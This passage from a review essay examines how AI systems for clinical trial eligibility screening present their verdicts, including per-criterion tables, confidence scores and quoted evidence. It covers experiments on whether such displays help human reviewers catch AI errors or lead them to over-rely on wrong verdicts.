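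In the paper, a clinician also judged which of two systems' rationales was more useful, without being told which system had written each. The clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale to the zero-shot matcher's in 13 of 16 pairs and rated the other three as ties. In another 16 pairs, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale to the single-verdict matcher's in 11, rated two as ties, and preferred the single-verdict matcher's in three. The clinician especially valued the information on what remained unresolved and what would change the decision.

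We can learn little from these preferences about catching errors, though. In four of the comparisons with the zero-shot matcher, only the matcher's verdict agreed with the reference label. The clinician still preferred VERDICT's rationale in three of them and called the fourth a tie. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that an orderly account of a wrong verdict can be more appealing than a clumsy account of a right one.

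### When the record says nothing

The researchers traced all 59 cases on the second benchmark where VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels.

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in missing information differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| The benchmark judged relevance more loosely than strict eligibility | 14 |
| The model translated the text into logic incorrectly | 10 |
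| The criterion could not be settled from a patient's record | 3 |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements therefore came from the missing-information rule. Many may not be errors, because the benchmark doesn't specify its own rule. They are also the easiest kind for a reviewer to find, because VERDICT's output marks each value that a policy supplied. The ten translation errors are harder to spot. In a separate audit, a language model judged 94.3% of 348 criteria fully correct. Most of the faults were in negations or in how conditions were combined. In at least four of the 40 trials, the translation also dropped part of a numerical range, for instance by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18".

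One of the paper's examples shows how much a verdict can depend on the rule for missing information. A 65-year-old man developed symptoms of a blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement, and the trial required a confirmed clot of intermediate risk. VERDICT classified him as eligible, although the only inclusion criterion it could confirm was his age. It listed 12 things to check at the first visit, starting with whether he had a clot. The zero-shot matcher classified him as ineligible because the record did not mention the scan and the blood tests. The reference label was "eligible". A reviewer who saw only the two overall verdicts would think the systems had assessed the patient differently, when the difference came mostly from how they treat unmentioned tests.

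Including a policy in the prompt does not make a language model follow it. The decisions of two matchers agreed with the policy in 63% to 70% of cases without it in the prompt, and in 65% to 68% with it. Agreement reached just 71% to 81% even when the researchers applied the policy to each criterion themselves and left the model only to combine the results, which a few lines of code could have done without error.

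No rule is neutral, either. The paper points out that a strict rule disadvantages patients with thin records, which are more common among people with interrupted care, language barriers or poor insurance. It could not measure the effect because its patients were synthetic.

Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, fill in missing patient values before the solver runs. They noticed that a solver otherwise finds patients eligible too easily, because it can assign any missing value that makes them qualify. Their system therefore uses a language model to draw cautious inferences from the text. If a man walks independently and does his own shopping, for example, the model infers a good score on ECOG, a scale of how far illness limits daily life. The solver can then reject him for a trial that requires severely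 limited patients.

On records in questionnaire form, this system correctly identified about 76% of eligible patients and 76% of ineligible ones, compared with 91% and 25% for a model deciding alone. Qu and colleagues apply these rates to 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are eligible. The model alone would send 762 for review, 716 of them wrongly, while their system would send 268, 230 of them wrongly. Their system would also miss about 12 of the 50 eligible patients instead of four, an increase they describe as slight. On two other sets of records, it found fewer than 60% of eligible patients. The inference step raised average accuracy across the three sets only slightly, from 72.4% with the solver alone to 72.8%.

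A system can also ask a person for missing information. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a workflow for cancer trials in which a language model extracts seven values from a patient's description and fixed rules compare them with thresholds. A patient is eligible only if the text documents all seven. If a value is missing or unclear, the system emails the trial's investigator, reads the reply and applies the rules again. It sends a reminder after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48.

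TrialTriage would request the lung-cancer patient's ECOG score rather than infer it from his daily walks. Similarly, for the brain criterion, it would send an email to find out whether he has had a scan, as a good coordinator probably would.

TrialTriage classified all 90 synthetic cases correctly, but this is fairly weak evidence. Language models had written the cases from the same seven criteria that the rules applied. On one set of 30, more than half of the system's answers were wrong at first because the rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern corrected the rules and then reported the results for the same cases. He tested the email exchange on six cases and played the investigator himself. Four became eligible after he supplied the missing facts, and two stayed unclear because he replied that he had no information.

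The comparison with human reviewers may be more useful. Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of the cases and made five errors in 150 judgements. Two reviewers accepted a patient aged 83 when the limit was 80, and another overlooked a liver test of 57 when the limit was 40. The other two errors were treating a missing blood test as a failure and accepting a description of daily activity in place of a score. The case descriptions were two or three sentences long, and the reviewers had the thresholds available. Code should compare the numbers, even when a person will read the row afterwards.

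### Does a reviewer need the real reason?

Fok and Weld judge explanations by whether they help a person verify the answer, and they call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions made with AI advice. People often decide by quick intuition and work out an argument later, which others can still check. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a large linear model would be completely faithful but useless for checking a single case.

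The VERDICT paper starts from the needs of the person affected by the decision. A patient turned away from a trial, or an applicant refused a loan, wants the actual reason and assurance that addressing it will change the decision. A more accurate or better calibrated system would not provide either.

Of the two positions, Fok and Weld's is right for the lung-cancer patient. The system's explanation is "ineligible: clearance 52, minimum 60", but suppose the model based its verdict on an old diagnosis that the trial does not mention. The coordinator compares the two numbers and confirms the verdict. The patient is ineligible whatever the model based it on, so knowing the real cause would not improve the coordinator's decision.

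Two weeks later the patient has recovered from a bout of dehydration, and his clearance is 64. The coordinator enters the new result and runs the system again. The old diagnosis is still in the record, so the system rejects him again and gives a different reason. If she reads his table, she can overrule the rejection, because the protocol, not the system, determines eligibility. But if the hospital shows her only the patients the system accepts, she will never see him, and the advice to repeat the kidney test will not have helped him. How much faithfulness matters therefore depends largely on whether a person reviews the system's verdict before it takes effect.

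The brain row is a harder case for Fok and Weld. "There is no indication of brain metastases" sounds like the result of a search. If the system simply treats unmentioned conditions as absent, the coordinator would learn this from a faithful reason and know to ask about a scan, so the real reason would help her check a single decision. The empty passage cell partly gives her the same warning, as Fok and Weld could reply, but she can't tell from it whether the system searched for evidence and found none or applied a default.

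The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Fok and Weld exclude uses such as audits and debugging from their argument, and those are the uses where an unfaithful reason does the most damage. If coordinators repeatedly see kidney function given as the reason for rejections, the hospital may rewrite the kidney criterion, but that will stop the rejections only if kidney function was causing them.

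A solver gives a faithful reason for the step from criteria to verdict, but the language model still has to read the record. The VERDICT paper warns that a formal derivation may impress reviewers so much that they check the extracted evidence less carefully than they would check an ordinary written reason. It recommends displaying that evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output, but did not test whether this helps reviewers catch more errors.

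## Experiments that vary what the reviewer sees

Experiments can test whether it helps to put the evidence ahead of the verdict. The participants in the experiments below were online workers and students, and none of them screened patients. But these experiments compare scores, reasons and quoted passages on the same task, so they are more directly relevant to the choice between a score and a table than accuracy figures or expert grades are.

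### Scores against explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers guessed first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence score, meaning how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Workers who saw the score switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched at about the same rate whatever its confidence.

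The score led workers to trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate. Workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were even when its confidence was lowest. Distrusting a low-confidence answer therefore didn't help them, because their own answer was likely to be worse. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with bars showing how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. The bars had no clear effect on trust or accuracy, but only nine people saw them, so the study could have missed anything short of a large effect.

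*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people more chance of correcting it. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results significantly over showing confidence alone. The explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

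In a pilot study, the harm was smaller when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. One beer review ended negatively, and a reader who saw only its first sentence highlighted could easily have stopped reading there.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found no significant gain when they added short if-then rules to an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. Ten of the 100 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with four of the 100 who also saw the rule.

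These results are fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did not outperform the better of the person or the AI alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, disputes how much to conclude from this average. Explanations were associated with performance better than either the person or the AI alone in studies that told participants whether they had been right, and with worse performance in studies that did not.

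That comparison is between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every decision and still found no benefit. If feedback does matter, trial screening is at a disadvantage, because a coordinator who wrongly rules out a patient will probably never find out.

### Ten versions of a fact-checking assistant

Most of the early explanations showed which inputs had influenced the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested something much closer to a per-criterion table. People had to decide whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was factually accurate. The assistant was a language model that the researchers had trained to work in five steps:

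1. split the sentence into separate factual claims;
2. search the web for evidence on each claim;
3. select word-for-word quotes from the results;
4. give a reason and a verdict for each claim, citing the quotes;
5. give an overall verdict.

A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate, much as a patient is eligible only if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. In the researchers' example, the assistant splits a statement about strawberries into the claims that they contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily requirement. For the second claim, it cites a daily requirement of 40 mg and a content of 58.8 mg per 100 g. A reader can compare these figures just as they would compare a creatinine clearance of 52 with a minimum of 60.

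Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers for 1,918 sentences. The assistant was right on 87.7% of them, and online workers without help were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several workers. The main experiment used these 280 sentences, where a person had the best chance of improving on the assistant.

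Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group had no help, one saw the assistant's search results, and one saw the search results with the selected quotes. Six saw different combinations of the reasoning (always with the quotes), the verdicts and the confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" of two complete outputs, one for and one against the sentence being accurate.

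Without help, people were right 67.3% of the time. (A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown below.) Of the displays, only search results with quotes improved on this significantly, at 73.3%. Separating the sentences by whether the assistant was right shows why.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
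|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Overall verdict and confidence score | Above 71.3% | About 53% |
| Quotes, with a reason and verdict for each claim | 86% | About 43% |
| The same, with a confidence score | 84% | About 46% |

The approximate figures are conversions of the regression coefficients that Jain and colleagues report, so they could be off by a few points.

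The display with an overall verdict and a confidence score is like an eligibility output of "eligible, 0.82", and the claim-by-claim display with quotes, reasons and verdicts is like a per-criterion table. People who saw either display were significantly worse at judging the sentences the assistant got wrong than people who had no help. The claim-by-claim display seems to have been more harmful, but Jain and colleagues did not test the two displays against each other, and some of the ten-point gap could be chance. There is no sign that showing reasons and quotes beside a wrong verdict protected people from being misled by it.

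The claim-by-claim display also gave the most help when the assistant was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so that group scored 69.8% overall, not significantly better than with no help.

When people saw only an overall verdict, or reasoning without verdicts, they also did somewhat worse on the assistant's errors, but these drops were not statistically significant. They did clearly worse when a verdict came with a supporting argument or number.

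The debate did not make people more likely to accept errors, but it did not help them when the assistant was right either, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. The debate was twice as long as the next-longest display, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored the text. The assistant had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

People took longer per sentence with every form of help than with none, and they took the longest with search results alone.

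### The passage without the verdict

One group saw only search results and quotes, while the other saw much the same evidence plus the assistant's reasons and verdicts. Adding these conclusions reduced the number of correct answers by about 21 for every 100 sentences the assistant got wrong, and increased it by about seven for every 100 it got right.

A likely explanation is that people who see only the quotes must reach their own conclusion, while people who see the verdict can just agree with it. This fits the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Even a passage that makes an answer easy to verify, as Fok and Weld recommend, can go unused because a verdict beside it makes checking seem unnecessary. This explanation is an inference, since Jain and colleagues did not measure how carefully people read the quotes.

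*Show me the evidence* comes closer to measuring this. Its 208 participants each judged eight claims. For each claim, they were given the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants who saw no explanation opened 83% of the documents, compared with 55 to 57% for those who saw one. The paper's wording could also mean that these are the percentages of claims for which participants opened every document.

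Reading less of the evidence did not lead to measurably worse decisions. Participants accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and adding either kind of written explanation to the score and underlying evidence did not change these rates significantly. The experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every participant had access to it.

The researchers chose the claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones, which made the certainty percentage useless as a guide. Participants still accepted more of the high-certainty verdicts (63%) than the low-certainty ones (47%).

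The researchers originally planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, people given that question often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers instead had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. A coordinator has to decide whether the patient qualifies, which is closer to the original question, so she may attend to the evidence more readily than the main results suggest.

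In the lung-cancer example, a display without conclusions would keep the criteria and supporting passages but omit the verdicts and reasons. The clearance row would show "at least 60 mL/min" and "Creatinine clearance 52 mL/min", followed by a blank for the reviewer to fill in. She would be very unlikely to write "met" next to those numbers. The brain row would show neither a passage nor the verdict "not excluded", so she would have to decide for herself what the lack of any mention in the record means. The drawback is that she must make six decisions instead of reading six, and on a list of 20 criteria, most of the hidden verdicts would have been correct.

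Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If the accuracy rates in the table held for any mix of correct and incorrect verdicts, people would make more correct decisions with the full claim-by-claim display than with quotes alone once the assistant was right more than about 76% of the time. Suppose it is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. People who see only quotes would correct 64 of the 100 errors but get 186 of the other 900 cases wrong. People who see the full display would correct 43 errors and get 126 of the other cases wrong. That leaves 222 wrong decisions with quotes alone and 183 with the full display, compared with 100 for someone who accepted every verdict.

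These rates come from difficult sentences, and people would probably do better on easier ones. But when Jain and colleagues later had people rate all 1,918 sentences, even the people who had help did not match the assistant. More careful review can therefore catch more errors and still make the final decisions worse. A hospital that worries mainly about wrongly excluded patients may find this trade-off acceptable.

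### A case where reasons beat probabilities

One recent experiment found a large benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 students saw the AI's answers in a different form. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

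| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted (of 120) | Wrong answers corrected (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 22 | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 66 | 28 | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 82 | 29 | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 107 | 38 | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations did far better overall than students who saw probabilities, and they were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. But 41 of their 51 additional correct decisions came from accepting correct AI answers. They corrected 38 of the AI's errors, compared with 28 for the probabilities group, and that difference could easily be chance. (The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake.) Even with the best display, students left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

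The probabilities may also have been unusually unhelpful, because the AI often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. A better score might have narrowed the gap.

Cohen and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested 100 other students on visual puzzles. Students corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw probabilities and 16.2% when they saw written explanations. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and no display led to significantly better accuracy than the AI's answer alone. The two experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so the reason for the different results is uncertain. One possible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture.

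Eligibility criteria are more like LSAT questions in this respect, which favours written reasons. But a written reason can also persuade reviewers without helping them check the decision. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations led people to follow the AI more often, with no meaningful change in their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

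### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

If people introduce errors as well as correct them, it makes sense to give them only the cases where they are likely to help. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and left the other 280 sentences to people. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. Deciding those 280 sentences by majority vote raised overall accuracy to 89.3% when the voters had no help and to 91.3% when they saw search results and quotes. Both improvements were statistically significant.

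The assistant made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the 280 low-confidence sentences. People who were shown quotes reduced those 111 to about 43. The other 125 or so errors, more than half of the total, were in sentences where the assistant was confident. Nobody looked at those sentences, so no display could have helped people catch the errors in them.

The 91.3% figure also depends on having several people judge each sentence. Individually, people who saw quotes were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, while their majority vote was right on 84.5%. With one person per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%. A hospital will rarely have several coordinators vote on a patient. The researchers also chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to test it, and some of the people who saw quotes had already practised in earlier rounds.

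Routing helped much less in a broader follow-up. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on reading comprehension, difficult science questions, fact-finding and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending doubtful cases to people raised this to 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

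People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, which limited how much even perfect routing could help. The AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks it separated them no better than chance. Even with a better confidence score, routing would need reviewers with knowledge the system lacks. Trial coordinators may well have more of this knowledge than members of the public answering graduate-level science questions, but this has yet to be shown.

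For the items with the lowest confidence, Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

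Another of their methods resembles sending individual criteria to a reviewer. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those with a confidence below 0.8 to a person, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on reading comprehension and 10 points on fact-finding, but fell by 42 points on one set of science questions. On deception tasks it did not change, because the AI split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and wrote no question about whether one of the speakers was behaving suspiciously.

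A trial protocol already supplies the list of criteria, so a screening system is less likely to use the wrong questions. But these results come from only 122 items across eight datasets. Xu and colleagues also say in one place that people saw the AI's proposed answers to the smaller questions and in another that they did not. The experiment therefore can't establish whether withholding the AI's verdicts on individual criteria helps.

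### Practice, pay and deciding first

The benefit of quotes disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of workers, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. Their individual accuracy without help was 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences. On those 280, quotes did not significantly improve accuracy, and the complete display of quotes, reasons, verdicts and confidence lowered it to 70.0%.

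An experienced coordinator is probably more like these workers than like beginners. A table may add little to her accuracy, and its verdicts could still mislead her. Passages may still be useful to her, because the relevant line in a hospital record can be hard to find among thousands of words, whereas a practised fact-checker can find a source with a quick web search. The fact-checking experiment doesn't test this.

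Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, people working without help got 67.1% right if they could earn the bonus and 61.4% if they could not. But people who could earn the bonus and saw the quotes, reasons and verdicts got only about 40% of those sentences right.

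In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, a larger reward did reduce over-reliance. Perhaps this is because anyone who looks can see that a path goes through a wall, whereas even a careful reader may miss the error in a wrong verdict that comes with a plausible argument and a real citation.

Another remedy is to have the reviewer answer before seeing the system's answer. This has some support from the food-choice experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, where deciding first was one of the more demanding designs that helped people correct the AI's errors. A trial coordinator would fill in the blank beside "Creatinine clearance 52 mL/min" before seeing that the system had answered "met". If her answer differed, she would know which row to check again.

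Cohen and colleagues used this sequence with 27 students and another set of visual puzzles. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, which raised only their confidence.

Students gave up their first answer less often when they were more confident in it. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer in 82% of cases when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. Keeping the first answer is useful when the AI is wrong but harmful when it is right. Every student answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether answering first improved their decisions. The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation.

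### How far fact-checking resembles eligibility screening

Like eligibility screening, the fact-checking task is done claim by claim and needs a rule for missing information. Jain and colleagues counted sentences that people rated "unsupported" as inaccurate, so a lack of evidence always counted against a sentence. Trial coordinators may not all treat missing information in a patient's record the same way.

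The strawberry sentence contains two claims, while a trial can have more than 20 criteria. Judging 20 criteria independently from quotations takes considerably more effort than judging two claims, which is a reason to show the verdicts. But a reviewer who sees 20 verdicts may be even more inclined to accept them without reading the passages.

The error rates also differ. The assistant was wrong on about 40% of the low-confidence sentences, whereas trial-matching systems have been wrong on roughly one criterion in ten. Reviewers who rarely see an error may become less watchful, so a coordinator might notice a smaller share of errors than the fact-checkers did, although she would also have fewer errors to be misled by.

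The reason the assistant's verdict was wrong matters more. Jain and colleagues classified each case by the overall verdict alone and acknowledge that the search results and quotes behind a wrong verdict may have been sound. The clearance row is an error of that kind. The quoted passage, "52 mL/min", is the right one, and a reviewer who reads it without the word "met" has what she needs. If the system had quoted an outdated clearance of 72, a reviewer who saw only the passage would probably make the same mistake. People with quotes averaged 64.0%, barely above the 61.5% for people without help, but that average may combine a benefit where the quotes were sound with harm where they were not.

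## Screeners at work with per-criterion output

Most people in those experiments had no training in the subjects they were judging. Clinicians and research coordinators know far more about eligibility, and three studies have timed them screening patients with and without an AI system. Jin and colleagues ran a small pilot with TrialGPT, and Fang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with its successor, TrialGPT 2.0. *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening for oncology trials* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Mendel.ai's software on the hospital records of cancer patients.

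| | TrialGPT pilot | TrialGPT 2.0 | Randomised oncology trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 2 doctors | 2 clinicians | Research coordinators |
| Material | 6 patient descriptions, 6 trials | 100 referral notes, 9 trials | 355 patient charts |
| Accuracy without AI | 91.7% | 94.2% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy with AI | 97.2% | 94.0% | 76.5% |
| Time without AI | 61 seconds per trial | 129.8 seconds for nine trials | 37.8 minutes per chart |
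| Time with AI | 35 seconds per trial | 58.4 seconds for nine trials | 37.4 minutes per chart |
| Time spent reading the record | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

The studies timed different parts of the review (last row), which probably explains much of the difference in time saved. Both TrialGPT studies started timing after the reviewer had read about the patient, and both found large savings. The oncology trial timed the whole chart review and found almost none.

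### Two doctors and 36 decisions

In the TrialGPT pilot, two doctors screened the same 36 patient-trial pairs. For each pair, one doctor had TrialGPT's predictions and the other did not, and each doctor had them for half of the pairs. The doctors worked 42.6% faster with the predictions. The accuracy figures correspond to one error with the predictions and three without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

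Both doctors co-wrote the paper, one as first author. Another author, a physician, wrote the patient descriptions from real referrals and manages four of the six trials. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody has yet shown whether the time saving carries over to routine work.

Jin and colleagues do not report how many of TrialGPT's own answers on the 36 pairs were wrong. If only one was wrong, a doctor who accepted every answer would also have scored 97.2%.

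The doctors had already read the patient's description when the timing began. They could therefore compare each of TrialGPT's explanations with what they remembered, which is easier than checking it against an unread record. For the same reason, TrialGPT could save them time only on the trial's criteria. The saving was similar for long descriptions (43.5%) and short ones (41.0%), as one would expect if the timing excluded reading them.

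### Nine trials in under a minute

The TrialGPT 2.0 experiment used notes on 100 patients referred to the US National Cancer Institute, averaging 325 words each. Two clinicians, both authors of the paper, considered every patient for the same nine trials. Each had the system's help for 50 patients and worked alone on the other 50. Assistance cut screening time by 59% for one half of the patients and 52% for the other.

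TrialGPT 2.0, the tool that assisted the clinicians, shows its fit score, confidence estimate and reasons together, and uses the fit score to place each trial in one of three categories ("Highly Recommended", "Possible Match" or "Low Fit"). It doesn't give a verdict on each criterion.

The original TrialGPT judged each criterion separately, but Fang and colleagues' new system judges them all together. It processes patient-trial pairs about three times as fast, writes 73% less text and ranks trials somewhat better on public benchmarks, but it makes some omissions harder to see. For the lung-cancer patient, a good summary would list the clearance of 52 among the reasons against and the lack of a brain scan under missing information. But if the system overlooked the brain criterion, the reviewer would see no empty cell where the judgment should have been.

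The confidence estimate is supposed to reflect whether the patient's record contains enough information. Fang and colleagues tested this by deleting details from 100 patient descriptions. Confidence fell more when they deleted something the trial depended on, such as a biomarker result, than when they deleted something irrelevant. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated, because a system can lower its confidence when information is missing and still be wrong far more often than its confidence implies.

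With assistance, the clinicians spent about 6.5 seconds on each trial. At four words a second, they could read about 26 words in that time, so they can't have read every explanation closely. Without assistance, they spent 14 seconds per trial, which is also too short to read a full list of criteria. They presumably knew the criteria well, since they judged the same nine trials a hundred times. Many decisions were probably obvious too, because 723 of the 900 pairs belonged in the lowest category.

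The percentage saving would have been smaller if the timing had included reading the patient's note. Reading 325 words takes about 81 seconds at the same speed. Adding this to both conditions gives 211 seconds without assistance and 139 with it, a saving of 34% instead of 55%.

To judge accuracy, Fang and colleagues had another clinician label all 900 pairs without seeing the system's output. If this clinician and the two timed clinicians agreed, their label was taken as correct. Otherwise, a fourth clinician decided. Labels from both timed conditions therefore helped determine the correct answers, which probably makes both accuracy figures somewhat too high.

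The two conditions had almost the same number of errors, but the kinds of errors differed. Some of the counts below come from subtracting published figures.

| Type of error | System alone | Clinicians with the system | Clinicians without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low Fit" pair marked "Highly Recommended" | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| "Highly Recommended" pair marked "Low Fit" | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Any error involving "Possible Match" | 88 | 49 | 36 |
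| Total | 99 | 54 | 52 |

The clinicians wrongly put forward a clearly ineligible patient once with assistance and 14 times without it. They must have corrected at least seven of the system's eight errors of this type, so they were not just accepting its answers. But they made 13 more errors involving the middle category, which covered patients who were ineligible for now but might qualify with more information or a change in their condition.

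Wrong rejections rose from two to four with assistance. These numbers are too small to show that assistance did harm, but they provide no evidence that it protected eligible patients. A later eligibility check would probably have caught most of the errors that assistance prevented.

The 13 clinical reviewers in the survey gave their highest average score, 4.92 out of 5, to "content safety", which covered only whether they had seen violent, offensive or otherwise harmful content. They gave lower scores for saving time (3.85) and for increasing their confidence in their decisions (3.92).

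### Trials that only the doctors found

Fang and colleagues also tried the system at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, where a tumour board (a group of specialists who discuss individual cancer cases) was already looking for suitable trials. For 27 patients between February and July 2026, doctors searched in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 produced its own list. The board then reviewed both lists together.

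The board recommended 54 trials. The system alone had found 37 of them, the doctors alone nine, and both had found the other eight. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. This is good evidence that the system finds options people overlook, though the board recommended only 45 of the 339 trials the system suggested. It isn't a test of the explanations, because every patient's case went through the same process.

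For three patients, all the recommended trials came from the doctors. In each case, the system had applied the criteria too literally:

- It excluded a patient from a trial of first treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The doctors knew that the patient had received it when his or her lung tumours were mistaken for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
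- It rejected a trial that closely matched a patient's biomarkers because the protocol required the cancer to have progressed on a particular drug, with no other treatment since. The patient had received another treatment in between.
- It ranked promising trials low for a patient in poor general health with severe illnesses, including advanced dementia. The doctors still considered the trials worth discussing.

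A written reason could have helped a doctor catch the chemotherapy error. Reading "previous chemotherapy" would show her what to question, but a low fit score alone would not. A row-by-row check would probably have confirmed the rejection over the intervening treatment, though, because the patient did fail the criterion as written. For the patient with dementia, the system's caution may not have been a mistake.

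The doctors had found all these trials through their own search. If the hospital had given them only the system's top suggestions, they might never have opened the explanations for the trials the system had ruled out.

### Full charts and no time saved

In the randomised oncology trial, accuracy rose by about five percentage points, removing nearly a fifth of the errors. The trial used past records, so it didn't test whether more patients would have enrolled. An interim report, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* (2024), describes software that looked for 13 common eligibility criteria.

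Published accounts of the trial give slightly different figures. OncoDaily's *Ahmet Dirican*, a post by an oncologist, reports accuracy of 71.5% for people, 59.9% for the AI and 76.1% for people with the AI. People were more accurate with the AI's help on either set of figures. If the 59.9% figure is right, people with the AI also did better than either alone (complementary performance), which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found to be unusual.

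A system less accurate than its users can still help them if it finds passages they would have missed and they can recognise its mistakes. The display may have helped them do this. Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* describes an AI that "highlighted eligibility cues" for two research coordinators. If the coordinators saw only these highlights, the display resembled the quotes without verdicts that helped people in the fact-checking experiment. But the description is a single phrase on the blog of a company with its own trial-matching system, and the coordinators may also have seen the AI's answers.

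The largest gains were on biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. A chart usually states these facts somewhere, so the main difficulty is finding them. According to Dirican, the AI struggled with ECOG scores and with judgements that depended heavily on context. This pattern fits the distinction between criteria that a quotation can settle and those it can't.

Parikh and colleagues report that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, limited performance in some areas. Staff also made the opposite mistake of doubting the AI when it was right. In those cases, Parikh writes in OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone. An average gain of five points can therefore include criteria on which assistance made people less accurate.

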